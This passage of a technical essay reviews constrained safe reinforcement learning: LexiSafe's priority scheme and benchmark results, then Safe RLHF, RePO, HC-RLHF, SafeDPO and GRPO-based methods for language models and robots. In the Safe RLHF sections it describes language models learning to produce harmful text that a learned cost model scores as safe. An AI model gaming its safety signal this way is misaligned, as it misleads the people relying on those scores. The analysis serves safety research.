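The brisk policy exceeds the collision budget, and the evasive policy, which avoids other cars by crossing solid lines, exceeds the budget for rule violations. Of the two that remain, the smooth policy is more comfortable, so the car follows it. Under a strict priority order, the car would follow the evasive policy because it has the fewest collisions.

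Checking the traffic rules first would leave the same two policies, because the order matters only when no policy meets all the budgets. With a collision budget of 0.7, only the evasive policy passes the first phase, and it fails the second. The formal definition does not specify a policy in this case, although a designer who ranks collisions first would presumably want the evasive one.

Yang and colleagues tested two costs, crashes and speeding, in both priority orders on recorded data from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In each case, the first-ranked cost fell first, followed by the second. The reward then rose while both costs stayed within their budgets. This shows that the phases can work in sequence, but not how the agent would resolve a conflict.

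The LexiSafe paper also compares its method with implicit Q-learning on a weighted sum of the reward and both costs. None of the crash weights tested, which ranged from 10 to 5,000, produced a satisfactory policy. However, the weight on speeding stayed at 1 throughout and the comparison used only one driving dataset, so the result is weak evidence about what a well-chosen pair of weights could achieve.

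### When the priority order becomes a cost limit

Yang and colleagues call safety a "non-negotiable priority", but their second phase maximises reward among all policies within the cost budget. Where a single error ends the run, a policy's cost equals its risk. The delivery robot's four policies illustrate the second phase, with values and risks of 10 and 0.20 for A, 7 and 0.05 for B, 2 and 0.01 for C, and 8 and 0.12 for D.

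| Cost budget | Choice under LexiSafe's definition | Choice under strict priority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | None | C |
| 0.01 | C | C |
| 0.10 | B | C |
| 0.15 | D | C |
| 0.25 | A | C |

The definition matches strict priority only when the budget equals the lowest attainable risk. With a larger budget, the problem is an ordinary constrained one, and the policy from the first phase is only a starting point. LexiSafe also loses the main practical advantage of a priority order, because the designer still has to choose a budget.

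In the evaluation, too, Yang and colleagues count a policy as safe if its cost is within the limit, and they state that how far below the limit it falls is irrelevant. Under a strict order, a policy with a lower cost would rank above one with a higher cost, whatever their rewards.

### What the data bounds cover

Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost of the policy from the first phase exceeds the budget by at most a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. They prove the same kind of bound on how far the final policy's reward falls short of the optimum. Halving either margin takes four times as much data. The amount needed also grows with the fourth power of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), linearly with the number of network layers and, up to logarithmic factors, linearly with the number of parameters. With several costs, the safety phases need more data as the number of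 phases grows.

With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, the horizon factor alone is 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, while the benchmark datasets contain roughly 2,000 runs per task. The bounds therefore describe how the need for data grows, not how much data is enough. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be loose for deep networks.

The bounds require that the optimal policy meets the budget, that the networks can represent the true value function of every policy, and that the data cover everything the learned policy does. If the policy takes some action in 10 per cent of steps and the data contain it in 0.1 per cent, the coverage constant is at least 100, and the data requirement grows by the same factor. If the action never appears in the data, the bounds do not apply. A designer can't easily check coverage in advance, because it depends on the policy that the agent will learn.

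A more basic gap is that neither bound covers the final policy's cost. The first covers the cost of the first policy, and the second covers the reward of the final policy. Suppose the risk limit is 0.10, the first phase produces C and the second ends at A. C is within the limit, and A's value is at least that of B, the best permitted policy. Both bounds hold, but the robot follows A, which has twice the permitted risk.

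### Results on twelve benchmark tasks

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, DSRL, has 38 simulated tasks with more than 75,000 recorded runs. They collected the data by training safe reinforcement learning agents under various cost limits, so the records include many violations. Their protocol tests each algorithm with cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and of 10, 20 and 40 in MetaDrive and Bullet-Safety-Gym. It divides each cost by its limit and averages the results.

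Yang and colleagues say they followed this protocol, but do not state the limits they used. They trained LexiSafe five times on each of 12 tasks and tested it in 250 runs per task. Its competitors were:

- BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded runs that meet the limit
- COptiDICE, which corrects for the difference between the recorded states and actions and those of the new policy
- CPQ, which penalises actions unlike the recorded ones
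- FISOR, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, which aims for no violations at all
- LSPC-O, the earlier method with the frozen network

The table shows rewards, with costs in brackets. A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return in the benchmark data and 1 to the highest. A cost below 1 is within the limit. Yang and colleagues left out CDT, a method that predicts actions from a desired reward and cost, so its column comes from Liu and colleagues.

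| Task | LexiSafe | LSPC-O | BC-Safe | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwimmerVel | 0.51 (0.92) | 0.44 (0.14) | 0.51 (1.07) | 0.66 (0.96) |
| HopperVel | 0.70 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.00) | 0.36 (0.67) | 0.63 (0.61) |
| HalfCheetahVel | 0.97 (0.69) | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.88 (0.54) | 1.00 (0.01) |
| Walker2dVel | 0.78 (0.40) | 0.76 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.04) | 0.78 (0.06) |
| AntVel | 0.98 (0.73) | 0.98 (0.45) | 0.98 (0.29) | 0.98 (0.39) |
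| BallRun | 0.22 (0.18) | 0.14 (0.00) | 0.27 (1.46) | 0.39 (1.16) |
| CarRun | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.97 (0.13) | 0.94 (0.22) | 0.99 (0.65) |
| AntRun | 0.65 (0.60) | 0.44 (0.45) | 0.65 (1.09) | 0.72 (0.91) |
| BallCircle | 0.71 (0.61) | 0.47 (0.01) | 0.52 (0.65) | 0.77 (1.07) |
| CarCircle | 0.71 (0.58) | 0.72 (0.04) | 0.50 (0.84) | 0.75 (0.95) |
| DroneCircle | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.58 (0.60) | 0.56 (0.57) | 0.63 (0.98) |
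| AntCircle | 0.51 (0.51) | 0.45 (0.40) | 0.40 (0.96) | 0.54 (1.78) |

LexiSafe, LSPC-O and FISOR all stayed within the cost limit on all 12 tasks. LexiSafe's advantage over the other two is higher reward, and most of its lead over LSPC-O comes from AntRun and BallCircle. On three tasks, at least one other safe method in Yang and colleagues' comparison earned more reward than LexiSafe. The differences on Walker2dVel and CarCircle were only 0.01, but LSPC-O and BC-Safe both did clearly better on DroneCircle. LexiSafe's cost was higher than LSPC-O's on 11 of the 12 tasks, so a strict priority for safety would favour LSPC-O on those 11.

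Including CDT weakens the claim that LexiSafe is the best method. CDT earned more reward than LexiSafe while staying within the limit on six tasks, although it exceeded the limit on three others. The competitors' numbers match those published earlier by Liu and colleagues and by Koirala and colleagues, so they probably come from separate experiments with different numbers of training runs. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

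The selection also leaves out Safety-Gymnasium's goal, button and push tasks, which are among the hardest in the benchmark. On two button tasks with a car, for example, LSPC-O stayed within the limit but earned a reward slightly below 0. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that met the constraints on 35 of the benchmark's 38 tasks.

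Averaging over three limits can also hide violations. A policy with a cost of 30 at limits of 20, 40 and 80 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest limit. Each cost is also an average over episodes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) therefore cautions that results on this benchmark do not show that a policy is safe in every state.

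All these tests ran the finished policy in a simulator. Without an accurate simulator, the operator of a real plant would have to judge the policy from the records alone. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) presents a procedure for this case, which selects recorded runs for the agent to learn from. It certifies the selection as safe where the data allow it, and otherwise returns a conservative selection explicitly marked as uncertified.

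## Helpfulness and harm as separate signals in language models: Safe RLHF

No sensor can detect a harmful sentence the way a driving simulator can detect the crashes in LexiSafe's records, so developers who want a cost signal for a language model usually have to learn one from human judgements. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one network to score a response's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, and then treated harm as a constraint.

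### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. People compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. If two responses score R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a response that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty with weight β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the model close to its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more reliable.

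Annotators who must pick the better of two responses overall have to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers in full, which is more helpful but less safe.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

In Safe RLHF, annotators first label each of two responses as safe or harmful. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. Annotators then rank the two responses separately for helpfulness and for harm.

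The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model C uses the harm rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, it minimises

−ln σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − ln σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − ln σ( s₂C(y₂) )

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term only fixes differences, since adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so the sign of the cost becomes a verdict.

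Dai and colleagues originally wanted C(y) ≤ 0 for every response. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the Safety Gym experiments. The language model maximises (R − λC)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the combined signal on a similar scale as λ changes.

### Three rounds with a seven-billion-parameter model

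The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a model that gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts. In each of three rounds, researchers collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The threshold for the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

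Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to be harmful, against 2.45 per cent for the final model, Beaver-v3. When people compared responses in pairs, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

Harmful responses fell sharply, but this reflects three rounds of new data and attacks as well as the constraint. Many of the evaluation prompts targeted the harm categories or came from attacks on earlier models, so the 2.45 per cent rate does not show how often the model would respond harmfully in everyday use.

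### One response as one action

*Safe RLHF* deals with single questions and answers. If a whole response counts as one action, the model acts once and the episode ends. The constrained MDP then reduces to

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d

where x is a random prompt and y the model's response. There are no later states to plan for, and discounting plays no role.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. This makes little difference to the constraint in Safe RLHF, because the reward and cost models score only the finished response. In a conversation, however, several harmless-looking answers may add up to dangerous instructions. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore models continuing conversations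 as a CMDP with an infinite horizon, and proves that its two algorithms converge.

The safety signal also now comes from a cost model rather than a sensor such as a contact switch. A contact switch may fail occasionally, but a robot cannot easily learn to collide without triggering it. A language model, however, can learn to write harmful text that the cost model rates as safe, because training rewards low cost scores. Offline agents have a similar problem with underestimated costs.

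The cost model classified 95.62 per cent of test responses correctly in the first round of Safe RLHF, but only 84.54 per cent in the second, when the data included the new attacks. With an error rate of about 15 per cent, it cannot reliably confirm that only 2 per cent of responses are harmful, so human labels remain necessary. Collecting fresh responses in each round helps because annotators can then correct the cost model's errors that the language model has begun to exploit.

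### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Ninety responses have a cost of −3 and ten have a cost of +5. The average cost is (−270 + 50)/100 = −2.2, which satisfies a limit of 0, although 10 per cent of the responses are harmful.

Averages also caused trouble in earlier cases, but costs there were never negative, so a safe episode counted as 0 and could not make up for more than one episode's share of the budget. Here, every safe answer has a negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. The size of this offset also has little to do with real safety. If σ(C) is read as the probability that a response is harmful, lowering a cost from −3 to −10 reduces this probability by only about 5 percentage points, yet it offsets a harmful response with a cost of +7.

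A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a limit of −3, the model in the example fails. But if its ninety safe responses become slightly more cautious and score −3.9, the average falls to −3.01 and the model passes, even though it still gives the same ten harmful answers.

The table shows how other constraints treat the example.

| Quantity limited | Value in the example | After the safe responses reach −3.9 |
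|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −2.2 | −3.01 |
| Share of responses with a positive cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of max(C, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompts with a positive average cost | 10 | 10 |

The share of positive costs is an error indicator, so a budget of 0.02 means that at most 2% of responses may have a positive cost. But this measure ignores severity, counting a cost of 0.1 the same as a cost of 5. The average of max(C, 0) accounts for severity and doesn't let safe responses offset harmful ones. A limit on the average cost for each prompt prevents offsetting between prompts, but responses to the same prompt can still offset each other. For example, if the model gives two responses to a prompt equally often, with costs of −6 and +5, the prompt's average cost is still negative. Another option is to limit CVaR, which averages only the worst responses.

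In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem "safety compensation" and penalise max(C, 0). Their algorithm, RePO, sorts each batch of responses by the sign of the cost, then trains on reward alone for the safe responses and on reward minus a weighted cost for the harmful ones. Since max(C, 0) is never negative, the weight can only rise, and they cap it. Once the weight reaches the cap, it stays fixed, so RePO reduces violations without ruling them out.

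They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other on recorded preferences. These are the results for Alpaca-7B:

| Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
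| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

The model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below the limit of 0, yet more than 9 per cent of its responses have a positive cost. With a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92, and 23 per cent of responses had a positive cost. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not improve the model further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

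The last two columns also suggest that training exploits the cost model. GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts from the cost model, and even for the untrained model it found 20 percentage points fewer safe responses. For Safe RLHF the gap grew to 39 points, and GPT-4 ranked the method below SACPO, whereas the cost model ranked it above. The same cost model supplied RePO's training signal, so GPT-4's figures are the more independent evidence, and RePO still scores better on them.

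### Safety guarantees with a confidence level

Meeting the limit on the training prompts doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, works in two stages:

1. Train the language model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
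2. Generate responses to the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound on the average cost. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The bound uses Student's t distribution, like the update test of Berducci and Grosu. But the test responses come from the new model itself, so the bound doesn't require importance weights. If the costs are normally distributed, the probability that the method returns a model that exceeds the cost limit is at most δ.

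In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 0.1, this would happen about 4 per cent of the time. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials do not show whether the test can catch an unsafe one. In single runs at five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 29.

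The guarantee covers only the average learned cost, for prompts like those in the test. The model with ninety costs of −3 and ten of +5 has a standard deviation of 2.4. With 4,000 test responses and δ = 0.1, its upper bound is about −2.15, so it would pass a limit of 0. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on the rankings, without the safety labels. Rankings do not determine where zero lies, so a limit of 0 does not separate harmful from harmless responses as it does in Safe RLHF.

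More recent work extends the guarantees. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a successor to HC-RLHF that constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average cost. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model run during training, including altered versions used only to collect feedback, to meet the harm constraints, and proves that they all do with high probability.

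### Training directly on preference pairs

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a reinforcement learning phase. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids all three by raising the probability of the preferred response in each recorded pair relative to the other one. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best policy for a reward R is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y)/β )

where π_ref is the starting model. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore already contains the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO fits this ratio to the preferences.

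*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds safety by changing the training data. As *BSO* (2026) explains, SafeDPO swaps the two responses if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. The refusal in the serial-killer example then becomes the preferred response. This creates a priority order in which the safe response always ranks above the unsafe one in mixed pairs, and helpfulness decides between two safe responses. Because each response is labelled separately, a very safe answer cannot compensate for a harmful one.

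SafeDPO also requires a larger gap between the responses in mixed pairs. Kim and colleagues report that this extra margin can increase safety without changing the theoretical optimum, while *BSO* describes it as a heuristic. Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters on a benchmark derived from the Safe RLHF data. They reported close to 100 per cent safety but more conservative behaviour, as one would expect from strict priority.

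A designer who wants to keep harm under a set limit, rather than give safety priority over helpfulness, can keep the Lagrange multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) first trains a model on helpfulness preferences with ordinary DPO. It then trains a second model on harm preferences, using a multiplier for the constraint and the ratio of the first model's probabilities to the starting model's as the reward. The method trains two models instead of three, or only one if a suitable helpful model already exists.

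Training with multipliers can oscillate here too. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) says it is an open question in constrained language model training how to guarantee convergence for the final model rather than for an average of saved models, and proposes an algorithm that does so.

### Several scores in group-based training

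Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several responses to a prompt. From each response's score, it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training favours the response. When each response has several scores, the result depends on whether the algorithm adds them up before or after this step.

Suppose a group has two responses, and each response gets 1 point for each of two requirements it meets. If one response meets neither requirement and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, which normalise to −1 and +1. If the other response meets both, the totals are 0 and 2, which also normalise to −1 and +1, so meeting the second requirement earns no extra credit. *GDPO* (2026) normalises the scores for each requirement separately before adding them, which gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second.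 *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that adding the scores first always discards such information about trade-offs.

Separate normalisation can also exaggerate small differences. In a group of two, costs of −3.0 and −3.1 become +1 and −1, just as costs of +5 and −3 do, so training may optimise for marginal safety gains among responses that are already safe.

The order of the steps can even leave a Lagrange multiplier with no effect. Suppose four responses to a harmful request differ only in their harm, which is 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the penalised score is −(1 + λ) times the harm. The scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1 when λ = 0, and 0, 0, −5 and −5 when λ = 4. Normalising either set gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training does not change even as the multiplier keeps rising.

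*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports this failure in a model that answers questions about images. The operator sets one budget for assisting with harmful requests and another for refusing legitimate ones. The harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. In a separate failure, the scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. With that error, a true rate of 2 per cent is scored as 18 per cent. The refusal multiplier then rises and pushes the model to refuse less, even though the model is within its refusal budget.

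| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% |
| Budget, with the scorer's error | 7.6% |
| Budget, with the multiplier cancelled | 10.2% |
| Budget, with both problems repaired | 4.8% |

The repaired version was less harmful than standard GRPO on 1,037 adversarial prompts in all three training runs, and refused at most 2 per cent of 400 harmless queries. A constraint on a learned signal thus brought little or no benefit until the researchers corrected both the measurement and the way the multiplier affected the policy. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise aims to make a higher multiplier lead to stronger enforcement.

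### Robots that take instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output a robot's movements. Their actions have consequences over many steps, so the full constrained MDP applies again. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define safety requirements, search for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, train the model under constraints and then test it. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), each safety cost has its own budget. According to a third-party summary of *SafeVLA*, the method reduced the cost of violations on mobile manipulation tasks by 83.58 per cent and improved task performance by 3.85 per cent.

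*SafeDojo* (2026) trains such models in a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings. It uses GRPO, normalises reward and cost separately, and combines them with a Lagrange multiplier. The real robot's safety therefore also depends on how well the simulation predicts accidents.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on average cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It trains a critic to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. The robot pursues its task while it can stay safe and focuses on recovering when it nears unsafe states, much like the agents in MESA. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. But the critic's training targets come from another model's safety scores, so the robot may repeat that model's mistakes.

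*VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone leaves safety dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs, so it adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs. This approach is better suited to preventing collisions, which can be defined geometrically, than harmful text, which has no comparable definition.

### One combined reward or separate signals

The case for a single reward is partly practical, since one score needs no multiplier and so avoids the oscillation a multiplier can cause. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes a system that predicts politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and adds the four scores with equal weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a separate cost but returns to a fixed penalty.

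In theory, the Kullback–Leibler penalty gives each fixed weight on the cost exactly one best policy, so the ties in the delivery robot example do not occur here. If the multiplier settles at 1.5, a fixed weight of 1.5 has the same optimum. The multiplier's remaining advantage is that it finds the weight within a single training run.

Separate signals have a clearer advantage in labelling. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, but only 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The two methods differ in both their labels and their training rule, so it is unclear which caused the difference in results.

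To test the training rule, Dai and colleagues kept the reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight, trying seven values between 0.01 and 100. Low weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above favoured safety at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the results.

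This is evidence for adjusting the weight during training, but the test omits the most informative weight, the one the multiplier settled on. The published formula for the fixed weights, R − νC, also lacks the division by 1 + ν. If the runs used this formula as written, a weight of 100 made the cost signal overwhelm the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which could explain some of the poor results at high weights.
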